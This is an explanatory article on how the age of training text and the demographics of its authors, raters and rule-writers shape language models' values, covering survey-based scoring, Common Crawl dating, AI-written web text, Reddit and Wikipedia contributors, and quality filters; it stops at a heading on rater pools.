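# Old text and unrepresentative authors and raters: how the makeup of training data shapes the values of language models

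## How can training data give a model the values of a certain time and group?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Its developer first trains it on an enormous collection of human writing, then trains it further to answer questions usefully. People from particular times and groups supply the material at every step. When the model is asked whether the death penalty is ever justified, its answer draws on what those people wrote, chose or prescribed.

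Training data raises two worries about a model's values. Much of the text may be old, so that the model repeats opinions the public has since dropped, a danger that researchers warned of in 2021 and called "value lock-in". The people who write online, or who are paid to score a model's answers, may also not resemble the public. How far either worry is justified depends on how training works and on what counts as a model's "values".

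### From text to answers

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, divides training into two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model processes books, articles and websites and learns to estimate the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Nobody marks the text as right or wrong. The body of text is called the pretraining corpus, and a model that has gone through only this phase is called a base model.

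This procedure does not separate facts from opinions. If sentences about marriage in the corpus mostly continue in one way, a model that predicts well will continue them that way too. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) describes the result as a statistical prior over human opinions, meaning a set of starting odds that later training can shift. Authors do not influence this prior equally. Someone who posts every day leaves far more text than someone who never posts, and a page from 2012 counts as much as a page from last month unless the developer adjusts for date.

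Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They then use preference training, in which people called raters are paid to compare or score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. AI systems now do part of this work. Anthropic, for example, has its Claude models write training conversations and rank possible responses.

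Training can also draw on a written document, so the few people who write its rules influence the model's values too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names Amanda Askell as its primary author and Joe Carlsmith as the writer of significant parts, with contributions from three other named people, many more inside and outside the company, and several Claude models. Dozens of people have contributed text directly to OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, and any employee can propose changes, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI also acknowledges that training may lag behind updates to the document, so the latest rules may not describe the model in use.

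Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed small open models through post-training and repeatedly asked them 550 questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Most of the change in the models' values came from training on example answers. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with the older chatbot GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the rise in the first tenth of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a machine-written set of instructions and answers, barely moved towards neutrality and became more supportive of immigration.

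Preference training on a standard dataset then changed the model's stances fairly little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same side and choosing between them revealed almost nothing about values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that did differ in values, preference training could reshape the model's stances. A rater pool (the set of people a developer employs to choose between answers) may therefore be very unlike the public and still have little effect on a model's stance on a topic, if the answers its members compare always take the same side. The experiment does not show how much of a model's final stance pretraining had already fixed.

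When post-training data contains lopsided opinions, the model can end up more lopsided than the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, with groups defined by party, education or religion. They trained three small base models on mixtures in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100%. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly sided with the larger group more often than its share of the examples. Letting them reason first brought the rate close to that share. On other questions, the models also moved towards the larger group, but less. The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, because the models in the study learned from little besides survey answers, while commercial training mixes opinion questions with much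 other material.

### Lag and skew

Temporal lag is the time gap between the opinions recorded in training data and those held today. An aunt who emigrated in 1995 and still describes her home country's manners as they were that year has a similar lag of about three decades.

Demographic skew is the difference between a group's share of authors or raters and its share of the population. Suppose a town holds its planning meeting on a weekday afternoon. If retired people make up 20% of the town but 50% of the attendees, the skew in their favour is 30 percentage points.

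Training text can be outdated, unrepresentative, or both. Unrepresentative text distorts a model's values only on questions where overrepresented and underrepresented groups disagree, and outdated text does so only where opinion has changed since people wrote it.

Public opinion changes in two ways. Cohort replacement is the change that comes from older generations dying and younger ones reaching adulthood. It can shift a country's average opinion over decades without anyone changing their mind. Period change comes from living people of all ages changing their minds. It can happen within a few years, and old text then no longer reflects the views of even the people who wrote it.

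### What a model answers and what it expects others to answer

For four years, American pollsters asked people whether they approved or disapproved of the way Joe Biden was handling his job as president. A model asked this question directly gives its own view, or stated stance. If it is instead asked what percentage of American adults would choose each option, it gives a predicted opinion. Like a person, it could answer "approve" to the first question and "about 40 percent approve" to the second without contradicting itself.

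A model's answers can differ widely from the public's. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that one OpenAI model, tuned with human feedback, approved of Biden with a probability above 99 percent. That would be an absurd forecast of American public opinion, though it is merely one-sided if taken as the model's own stance.

Developers' written rules further separate a model's stated stances from its estimates of public opinion. Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed and generally to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, and OpenAI wants its models to avoid steering users with an agenda. A recent model may well decline to rate a president but readily estimate the president's approval. Its stated stance then reflects a developer's policy at least as much as anything in the pretraining corpus. The estimate is closer to knowledge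 and can go out of date independently of the stance. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four models to estimate the spread of answers in named countries, and the estimates tended to trail the latest survey by several years. This lag in predicted opinion does not show how old the same models' stated stances are.

Researchers also ask models to play many members of the public and then add up their answers. This role-play differs from both stance and prediction, and it is often inaccurate. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested both role-play and direct estimation on 59 economic questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Post-trained models were generally better than their base versions at estimating the percentages but much worse at role-play, where they roughly doubled the real differences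 between groups. It is not clear that newer models have fixed this. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 97 to 100 percent of the answers from American characters played by GPT-6-sol favoured one side on three of five Pew questions.

### Scoring a model against a survey

Most of the evidence on models' values comes from opinion surveys designed for people. The two most common sources are Pew's American Trends Panel and the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries similar questions since 1981. Santurkar and colleagues turned 15 Pew polls into a test called OpinionQA, which has 1,498 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 60 American groups. They found that models' answers were far from the public's on most topics.

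The researcher first calculates the share of survey respondents who chose each option. This is usually done after reweighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others' so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. A pretraining corpus comes with no such weights. The researcher then needs a matching set of shares from the model. Santurkar and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. Many later studies have the model write out percentages, because some companies do not expose the probabilities and because written percentages have matched human answers more closely. This second method shifts the measurement towards the model's prediction of what people think, especially when the prompt names a population.

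To compare the two sets of shares, Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one set into the other. Moving one percent of answers by two options costs twice as much as moving it by one. The order of options matters here. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", and a measure that ignored order would treat both as equally wrong. With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the opinion alignment score for a question is:

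score = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 the greatest possible mismatch. Over many questions the researcher takes the average.

Suppose people's answers to a question with four ordered options split 40/30/20/10 percent, and a model's answers split 20/30/30/20. The running totals are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for the people and 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for the model. The distance is the sum of the gaps between these totals, 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. Dividing by 3 gives 0.17, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of 0.83.

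That sounds high, but other answers to the same question put it in proportion:

| Model's answers (%) | Gaps in running totals | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/30/30/20 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 60/30/10/0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.15, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 10/20/30/40 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

A model that spreads its answers evenly also gets 0.83, and one whose answers exactly reverse the public's opinions still gets 0.67. Real scores therefore bunch near the top of the scale, and a difference of a few hundredths can be meaningful. Liu, Kaneko and Chu put GPT-5's average over 66 countries and regions at 0.86. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.79 for Egypt to 0.90 for the United States.

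The first two rows matter most for questions of time and group, because the two models get the same score even though one leans towards the last option and the other towards the first. If the options run from traditional to liberal, the score alone cannot show whether a model is more traditional or more liberal than the public. To find out, a researcher has to look at the direction of the gaps, or score the model against several survey years and groups to see which fits best.

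### Where survey prompting misleads

Multiple-choice questions force a model to pick from a list, whereas an ordinary user would get a few paragraphs that might contain no clear position. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, reviews earlier criticism of this format and of how rephrasing a question or its options can change the answer. Bhatia and colleagues avoided the forced choice by letting models write freely and having GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 percent. That is decent agreement, but the results still depend on a second model's judgement.

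Technical settings matter just as much. Libovický put World Values Survey questions to a small Mistral model and measured the average squared gap from American answers. When the model reasoned first and the researcher sampled many responses, the gap was 0.022, about the same as between two Western countries. When he kept the reasoning prompt but took only the most probable response, the gap was 0.188. For comparison, the gap between Germany and Iran is 0.069. The same model therefore resembled either a Western country or no country, depending on a setting that some papers do not report. Even in the setup with the best averages, the correlations between answers were unlike those in any population in the comparison. People who want a larger public role for religion, for instance, tend to hold certain views on working mothers, and averaging each question separately misses such links.

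Some evidence is lost when a model refuses to answer. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the score and report them separately. Libovický dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably reject, and changed "your life" to "human life" in others. Daryani and colleagues discarded refusals and asked again. These choices are sensible, but the score then covers only the times the model answered, which may not be typical for models trained to avoid politics.

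The survey itself may also be in the training text. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires. GPT-5 could fill in the missing key word of an item 79 percent of the time. When told to aim for a given score, it missed by 0.1 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale. Han and colleagues did not test opinion polls, but Pew publishes its questions and results online, so similar exposure is likely. A model that repeated a published poll result would look accurate against that year's survey but would be out of date for the present. Grief-Albert and colleagues had Pew answers from 2019 and models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025, and they could not determine whether the models reproduced the opinions of one period or a blend of several.

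## How old is the text that models learn from?

The way developers gather pretraining text should produce a mix of periods. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes regular snapshots of the open web. Each snapshot, or crawl, has an exact date but includes pages that had already been online for years. Developers combine crawls from different years and add other sources such as books and encyclopedias. The cutoff date that a developer reports is only when this collecting stopped.

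### Dating a web page

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, tried to date the pages in C4, a corpus made by cleaning a single web crawl from April 2019. They took a random sample of one million addresses and looked up when the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, had first indexed each one. By this measure, 92 percent of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019. The rest formed a long tail, with a noticeable amount of text from 10 to 20 years before the crawl.

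The date when the Internet Archive first indexed a page is an imperfect proxy for the age of its text. The Archive had indexed only about 65 percent of C4's addresses, sometimes many months after a page appeared. It also worked faster in later years, so its records contain more first captures from those years, according to *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (2025). Late indexing makes text look younger than it is, and so does the scanning of paper documents. Google Patents, the website with the most text in C4, has many documents that began on paper. A patent from the 1970s that went online in 2013 would count as text from 2013 at the earliest. An address can also be much older than its contents. For example, the Archive may have first indexed a newspaper's front page in 1998, but the page now shows today's news.

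The modification dates that web servers report are little help in working out how old a page is. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (2024) found that only about 17 percent of responses included one. In a sample from a 2023 crawl, 53 percent of the times checked matched the crawler's visit to the second, presumably because the server had generated the page on request.

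### Old versions in new crawls

Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages, 479 million of them at new addresses. So roughly two thirds of the August pages and three quarters of the June pages came from addresses the crawler had visited before, though the text there may have changed.

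It is hard to say how much old text this brings in. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) fitted a statistical model to crawls from 2020 to 2025 and estimated that about 40 percent of domains belong to a stable core that every crawl reaches. But a domain is a whole site, which can publish new pages every day, and single pages turn over much faster. A crawl from 2019 and one from 2023 shared less than 0.4 percent of their pages. Repeat visits to the same address therefore explain little of the text that is many years old. Old text can also come back through a different address, as happened with Wikipedia.

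Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, worked out which version of Wikipedia a model knows best, and called the date of that version the model's effective cutoff. They relied on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Low perplexity means that the wording is familiar. They went through these steps:

1. They took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
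2. They measured the model's perplexity on the opening 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.
5. To check the result, they searched nearly four trillion tokens of open training data for copies of the same articles and matched each copy to the month it most resembled.

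Models trained on the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, had their lowest perplexity on text from March 2020. The Pile's copy of Wikipedia dates from the same month, and the corpus includes it three times. For a version of the Pythia model trained on the same corpus without the repeats, the low point was less sharp and came earlier.

The RedPajama models best matched Wikipedia's wording from mid-2019, even though their training data included a complete copy from March 2023. The data also included C4 and five web crawls from 2019 to 2023, which contained many older versions of Wikipedia articles, some from as early as 2016. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in the training data were from before 2023. An article typically appeared once in the 2023 copy and often several times elsewhere, so the models trained far more on the older wording.

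Developers try to remove repeated text, but their software can miss near-duplicates. Cheng and colleagues found a pair of documents in the web corpus C4 that differed only in spacing. RefinedWeb, another web corpus, excludes wikipedia.org. A Falcon model trained only on RefinedWeb was still best at predicting Wikipedia's text as it stood around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles.

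The last step of the method needs open data. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) quotes Marone as saying that the team also tried closed models but could not verify those findings. The result may also apply less to opinions than to reference text. Editors revise an encyclopedia article hundreds of times, which leaves many outdated versions to copy, but hardly anyone revises an opinion column. When Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on *New York Times* articles, grouped by month of publication, perplexity rose in early 2020, just when the models' crawls ended, so the reported cutoff was about right for that kind of text. The problem with such text is instead that no later version replaces an old column.

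### What newer models know

The models in *Dated Data* are now old, and so is LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2023. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) asked it questions whose answers had changed at least about five times since 2000. Its training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. Further training on questions with up-to-date answers raised its score for 2022 by up to 62 percent, even on questions that were not part of that training. Much of the newer knowledge must therefore have already been in the model but unused.

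In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 later models with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates when the average score fell sharply. Grok-4 did well up to late 2024, in line with the November 2024 cutoff its developer had declared. GPT-OSS-120B's average fell in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024.

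Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such double drops may come from separate phases of training, with a large body of text up to early 2023 and a smaller update after it. But in their results, at least eleven models from nine companies have their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended their main data collection within a week of each other. It seems more likely that the questions became harder at that point, or that all of these companies used a source that had less text from then on. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 47 percent of the questions from the middle period, and it may have known some of the answers.

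Different ways of estimating a model's date can also give different answers, so a model has no single "year" that one could measure and apply to its values. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) recovered the training cutoff to within ten months using a measure based on verb tense. When it asked models when recurring events had last taken place, the dates were scattered and much too early. A model that names Pyeongchang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics, for instance, is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021.

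### Free books and closed newspapers

Copyright makes old text easier to use than new text. In the United States, books published in 1930 entered the public domain only in January 2026. A developer who wants to avoid copyrighted material can use a collection such as Common Corpus, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes as "purportedly free of copyrighted works". Such a collection can include recent text under open licences, but any books whose copyright has expired will be very old.

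Plenty of old text is available. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, nearly all of it from the Internet Archive. The collection was made to train models of that period, and a general developer might use only a little of it. Text from 1900 may also do less harm than its age suggests, because its spelling and vocabulary mark it as old and a model can learn to link its opinions with that style. This may be harder with a blog post from 2012, which reads much like one from today.

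Some of the newest text has become harder to get. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, shows a drop in monthly volume from about mid-2023. Around that time, many publishers added instructions to their sites asking Common Crawl's crawler not to visit, probably because OpenAI and Google announced controls for AI crawling in August and September 2023. *Infini-News* does not claim that the blocks caused the drop, since it did not compare individual sites. The link is clear for the *New York Times*, whose articles Common Crawl removed from recent crawls and stopped collecting, as Cheng and colleagues report.

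News articles carry dates and are mostly recent, so losing them leaves a corpus with a larger share of older or undated pages. It also removes much of the text in which people argue about recent events. A developer can make up for some of this loss by paying publishers for access. Common Crawl also misses pages that require a login, which excludes a lot of social media.

### How large can the average lag be?

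The average page in a single crawl is fairly young. *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (2017), a study of popular German websites, put the average age of a page at 1.5 years in 2013 and projected 23 months for 2020.

C4 allows a rougher estimate. If the 92 percent of pages from 2011 to April 2019 were spread evenly across those years, their average age would be about 4 years. If the other 8 percent averaged 13 years, the average for the whole corpus would be just under 5 years. The Archive's records are weighted towards recent years, so the true average by its dates is probably lower.

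Developers usually use more than one crawl, though. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied three large open corpora: FineWeb-Edu, with crawls from 2013 to 2025; DCLM-Baseline, with crawls up to 2022; and Nemotron-CC, with crawls up to 2024. If every year had equal weight in FineWeb-Edu, the average crawl would date from 2019. By 2025, that would add six years to the pages' age, on top of their age when crawled. The real weights differ, but Thomas and colleagues say that developers tune their data for subject and quality without directly accounting for its date.

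The text also ages between the end of data collection and the moment someone uses the model. In the list that Pęzik and colleagues compiled, Claude Sonnet 4 came out 4 months after its declared cutoff, a version of GPT-4o after 10 months and GPT-OSS-120B after 13. If a model comes out 10 months after its cutoff and people use it at a steady rate for another 18, its answers come an average of 19 months after the cutoff.

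That delay can affect a model's judgements as well as its facts. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, which has a declared cutoff of December 2023, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. Its answer relied on older, less strict American limits, with no hint that they might be out of date. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024. A model with web search could have found the new limit, but only if it had treated the answer as dependent on the date.

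With these assumptions, the parts of the average lag look like this:

| Cause | Assumption | Years added |
|---|---|---|
| Age of pages when crawled | Between the German estimate and an even spread in C4 | 2 to 5 |
| Combining old and new crawls | Equal weight for each year from 2013 to 2025 | 6 |
| Old books | 1 percent of the text, 120 years old | about 1 |
| Delay before use | Release after 10 months, then 18 months in use | about 1.5 |

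Using only the latest crawl and no old books would give an average lag of roughly 4 to 6 years, while combining all the crawls evenly would give 9 years or more. The average can mislead, as the row on books shows, because one percent of very old text adds a year to it while leaving nearly all of the corpus unchanged.

Models' factual knowledge seems more recent than these averages suggest. LLaMA 2's answers were most accurate for a year about three years before its cutoff. Two versions of GPT-5.6, from 2026, answered questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 and did better on the more recent articles. This is good evidence against the idea that old text outweighs new text simply because there is more of it. But the evidence concerns facts, and a newer fact often contradicts an older one outright, so the finding may not extend to values.

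Thomas and colleagues also measured what a gap in time costs. They trained a separate small model on each year's text and tested each model on every year. Their yardstick is loss, the size of a model's errors in predicting the next token. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

excess loss = (loss of the model from year *s* on text from year *t*) − (loss of the model from year *t* on text from year *t*)

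The excess grew steadily with the distance between the two years. It was larger when models were trained on earlier text and tested on later text, which is how people use them, than when the order was reversed. The long tail of older text probably helps to explain the difference. The "years" appear to be crawl years, and a crawl from 2022 still contains pages from 2015, while a crawl from 2015 contains nothing from 2022.

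Part of the drift comes from changes in the crawler rather than in society. Common Crawl extended its coverage in 2017, and the number of sites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two corpora. The mix of subjects also changed most sharply that year. Loss reflects names, topics and writing style at least as much as opinions. The experiment therefore shows that models trained on old text predict new text less well, but not how much of the difference is due to values.

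### Text written by AI

Language models have produced a growing share of new web pages since late 2022. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and corrected for the software's errors. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026, up from nearly none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

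The share of AI-written text is 11.6 percent on the sites with the best connections to other important sites (Wix and the Internet Archive, for example) and 27.5 percent on the least connected, which include small businesses and personal pages. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore take in less of it. Filtering for quality does not keep AI-written text out entirely. Thomas and colleagues found that its estimated probability in FineWeb and Nemotron-CC was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply.

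Model-written text makes dates even less informative. A page that a model wrote in 2026 is new, but any opinion the model supplied comes from training data that is some years older. If the next model trains on that page, it learns the older opinion from text with a recent date. Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to shape the style and norms of later ones in this way, though they measured only how common model-written text is.

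The effect on values could be smaller than the 24 percent figure would imply, because that figure includes pages where a person held the opinion and AI only edited the prose. Chatbots also do not simply repeat the public opinion of their training years. Training on GPT-3.5's conversations made the Llama model of Bhatia and colleagues more neutral. AI-written pages may therefore spread an assistant's caution more than the public's earlier views.

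### A new law and older judgements

Suppose that a country legalised assisted dying in 2024. Within weeks, thousands of pages would report the vote and the law's conditions, and a model trained on them could state the new law correctly. But people would have been arguing for decades about whether assisted dying is right, in sermons, medical journals and online forums. The new law doesn't make any of their arguments false, and nobody updates a 2009 forum post to say that public opinion has changed. The model's answer about the law would therefore draw on text from 2024, but its answer about whether assisted dying is right would draw on text from the whole period.

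*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) measured a similar split for facts. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the province in many addresses. Of 67 models tested, at least 20 had learned about the reform. But when asked plainly which province an old address was in, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11 percent of their answers. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised the figure to as much as 100 percent for some models. Putting the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, helped much less. With reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68 percent of cases.

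Models do not always prefer the older answer. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, which Phan and Nguyen cite, four base models preferred the earlier of two successive officeholders in only about 4 to 10 percent of cases. The Vietnamese reform, by contrast, was very recent, and the old province names had appeared in decades of text. A moral debate that is much older than the law on its subject looks more like the Vietnamese case.

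Neither test includes a moral question, so the claim that moral judgements lag in the same way is still an inference. A researcher could test it by picking models that state a recent law correctly, asking them for their own view of its subject, and comparing the answers with surveys from before and after the law passed. The surveys are needed because parliaments often act years after public opinion has changed, so text from before the law may already contain the newer judgement.

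## Who writes the text, and who rates the answers?

The people who write a language model's training text and the people who rate its answers are largely separate groups, though critics often describe them together as young and educated. "Educated" is fairly accurate for both. "Young" is accurate for some websites and rater pools but not others, and for most of the text the authors' ages are unknown.

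### Who uses Reddit, and who writes on it

Reddit, a discussion site with public forums on almost any subject, is the usual example of a site with young authors. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026, and a quarter used Reddit. Use fell with age, from 40 percent of adults under 30 to 6 percent of those aged 65 and over. It rose with education, from 12 percent of people with a high school education or less to 36 percent of college graduates.

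These are rates within each group, so the table combines them with each group's rounded share of the population to show the makeup of Reddit's users as a whole. The last column covers only people who regularly get news on Reddit, and comes from Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025).

| Group | Share of US adults, roughly (%) | Use Reddit (%) | Estimated share of Reddit users (%) | Share of Reddit's regular news users (%) |
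|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 20 | 40 | 32 | 39 |
| Aged 30–49 | 33 | 35 | 46 | 46 |
| Aged 50–64 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| Aged 65 and over | 23 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| High school or less | 37 | 12 | 18 | 28 |
| Some college | 27 | 27 | 30 | 31 |
| College graduates | 36 | 36 | 52 | 41 |

By this estimate, people under 50 make up 78 percent of Reddit users but 53 percent of adults. Graduates are overrepresented by about 16 percentage points. People who rely on Reddit for news are younger than Reddit users overall, but a smaller share of them have a degree, so heavier use does not seem to go with more education. Two thirds of this group are men, and 63 percent are Democrats or lean that way.

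None of these people need ever have posted anything. A corpus contains words, and the amount of text that a group supplies through a site is the product of four quantities:

group's text = people in the group × fraction who use the site × words per user × fraction of those words that pass the developer's filters

Polls measure how many people of each age use Reddit, but not how much they write. Out of every 100 American adults, about eight are Reddit users under 30 and about four are Reddit users aged 50 to 64. If the older users each wrote twice as much, the two groups would supply roughly the same amount of text. A twofold difference is not large on a site where many people only read and a few post every day. Nobody can directly check how much each group writes, because Reddit accounts don't show users' ages.

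Reddit's American visitors, however, are only a little younger than the public. EMARKETER's *Reddit has outgrown its young stereotype* cites an estimate by Comscore, an audience-measurement company, that adults aged 35 and over made up 62 percent of these visitors in March 2026. About 70 percent of American adults are that old. Many of the visitors presumably arrive from a search engine, read one answer and leave, and would not tell a pollster that they use Reddit.

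Facebook and Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, keep much of their users' writing behind a login, where crawlers can't reach it, so a good deal of what older Americans write online never enters a corpus such as C4. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, Facebook use is fairly level across age groups: 69 percent of adults under 30, 71 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 59 percent of those aged 65 and over. Nextdoor is more popular with the oldest group (18 percent) than with the youngest (10 percent). Facebook's owner, Meta, can still train its own models on public posts.

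### Wikipedia's few writers

Wikipedia has far more readers than writers. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports an average of 508 million views a day across all languages, but just over 600,000 active accounts, meaning those that have made at least one edit in the past 30 days. About 45 percent of the active accounts, or some 270,000, work on the English edition. More than 15 million registered users have edited it at some point, so fewer than one in fifty of them are active now.

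Some authors are programs. Approved bots make nearly 40 percent of Wikipedia's edits. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has relatively few active editors but is the second largest by number of articles, because a program built by the linguist Sverker Johansson creates articles for it. Surveying the Cebuano editors would reveal very little about where that text came from.

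The best-known figure for the age of Wikipedia's editors comes from a 2010 study, cited in Wikipedia's own article *Wikipedia community*, in which the average contributor was in their mid-20s and barely 13 percent were women. Someone who was 25 then is about 41 today, so the average could have stayed the same only if younger people had replaced most of those editors. Many newcomers are students. Wiki Education, which is best known for getting university classes to write articles, brings in about 19 percent of new active editors on English Wikipedia, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). But earlier editors wrote most of the encyclopedia.

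Wikipedia makes up a small share of training data. Seets and colleagues put the English edition at a little over five billion words, about 0.2 percent of the nearly four trillion tokens of open training data that Cheng and colleagues searched for old versions of Wikipedia articles. Developers often repeat Wikipedia in their corpora, which raises its weight somewhat. They have also used it as an example of good text, which affects how every other page is judged.

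### What quality filters keep

Most pages in a web crawl are adverts, lists, fragments or spam, and developers use software to decide which ones to keep. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, a model from 2020, is the best-known case. It worked roughly like this:

1. OpenAI collected text that it considered good: Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up.
2. It took unfiltered pages from Common Crawl as a contrast.
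3. It trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart by their words.
4. It scored each crawled page and mostly kept those that resembled the good examples.

Reddit's users thus helped choose text they had not written. Their votes in the 2010s decided which pages served as good examples, and the classifier used those examples to select pages from the rest of the web.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and tested it on articles from American high school newspapers. They used each school's postal code to look up income and education levels in its area. They expected schools in wealthier areas to produce text closer to the formal, professional writing that the filter scores highly. The filter did give higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. In other tests, its scores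 did not match how factually reliable a news source was or whether a book had won literary prizes.

School newspapers are a clever choice because their articles all belong to one register, the kind of language used in a particular situation. Linguists distinguish register from dialect, which comes from a writer's social background. A text message and a legal brief differ in register even if one person writes both. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025), in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, stress that register and dialect are independent. A filter that favors encyclopedias over text messages selects by register, and that alone would not show that it disadvantages any group of people. But when Gururangan and colleagues tested the school newspaper articles, the filter sorted them by where the writers lived, even though they share a register.

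All the writers were teenagers and none had a degree, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of age or of a writer's own degree. The skew came from the wealth and schooling of the community around them. Some of it may also come from subject matter, because a school newspaper that covers national politics resembles Wikipedia more than one that covers the school's football team. Whatever the cause, less of the second paper's text ends up in the corpus.

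For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues gathered 10.3 million self-descriptions from the "about" pages of websites and extracted each creator's interests, social roles (such as a job) and location. They then applied ten filters to see whose pages would be kept. Some of the quality filters favoured certain topics over others, and filters meant to keep only English text missed English from some parts of the world. So a cleaning company, a yoga teacher and a university laboratory do not have equal chances of ending up in a corpus, even if they all write clear English.

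Developers have changed their filters since GPT-3. FineWeb-Edu, a large open corpus, uses a classifier trained on a language model's labels to select text for educational value. Such a filter probably favours textbook-like prose even more strongly than GPT-3's did, so the skew towards educated writing is unlikely to have gone away. None of these studies shows that filters favour young authors.

### Books, courts and newsrooms

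Professionals write much of the text in a corpus. Lawyers and engineers write the patents that make up much of C4, and corpora also contain newspapers, court judgments, medical journals, government reports and books.

Almost all of these authors are educated, and many are not young. Lawyers finish training in their mid-twenties at the earliest, scientists usually publish their first paper at about that age or a little later, and both may keep writing until they retire. Judges are rarely under 40. Reddit text may bring the average age of a corpus's authors below that of the public, but legal and scientific text probably raises it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, since that would require the ages of millions of authors, many of them anonymous. Grieve and colleagues note that developers usually describe the language they train on only in very general terms.

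The two kinds of text also differ in how often they express opinions. A forum thread may consist entirely of opinions about immigration or marriage, which patents don't contain. Reddit could therefore influence a model's values more than its share of the words suggests. But newspapers, sermons and works of philosophy also contain arguments about values, and their authors are mostly well into adulthood.

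Several kinds of evidence suggest that educated people wrote a disproportionate share of the training text: who uses the forums, who writes professionally and what the filters keep. The evidence that young people also wrote a disproportionate share comes mainly from who uses certain websites.

### The first published rater pools

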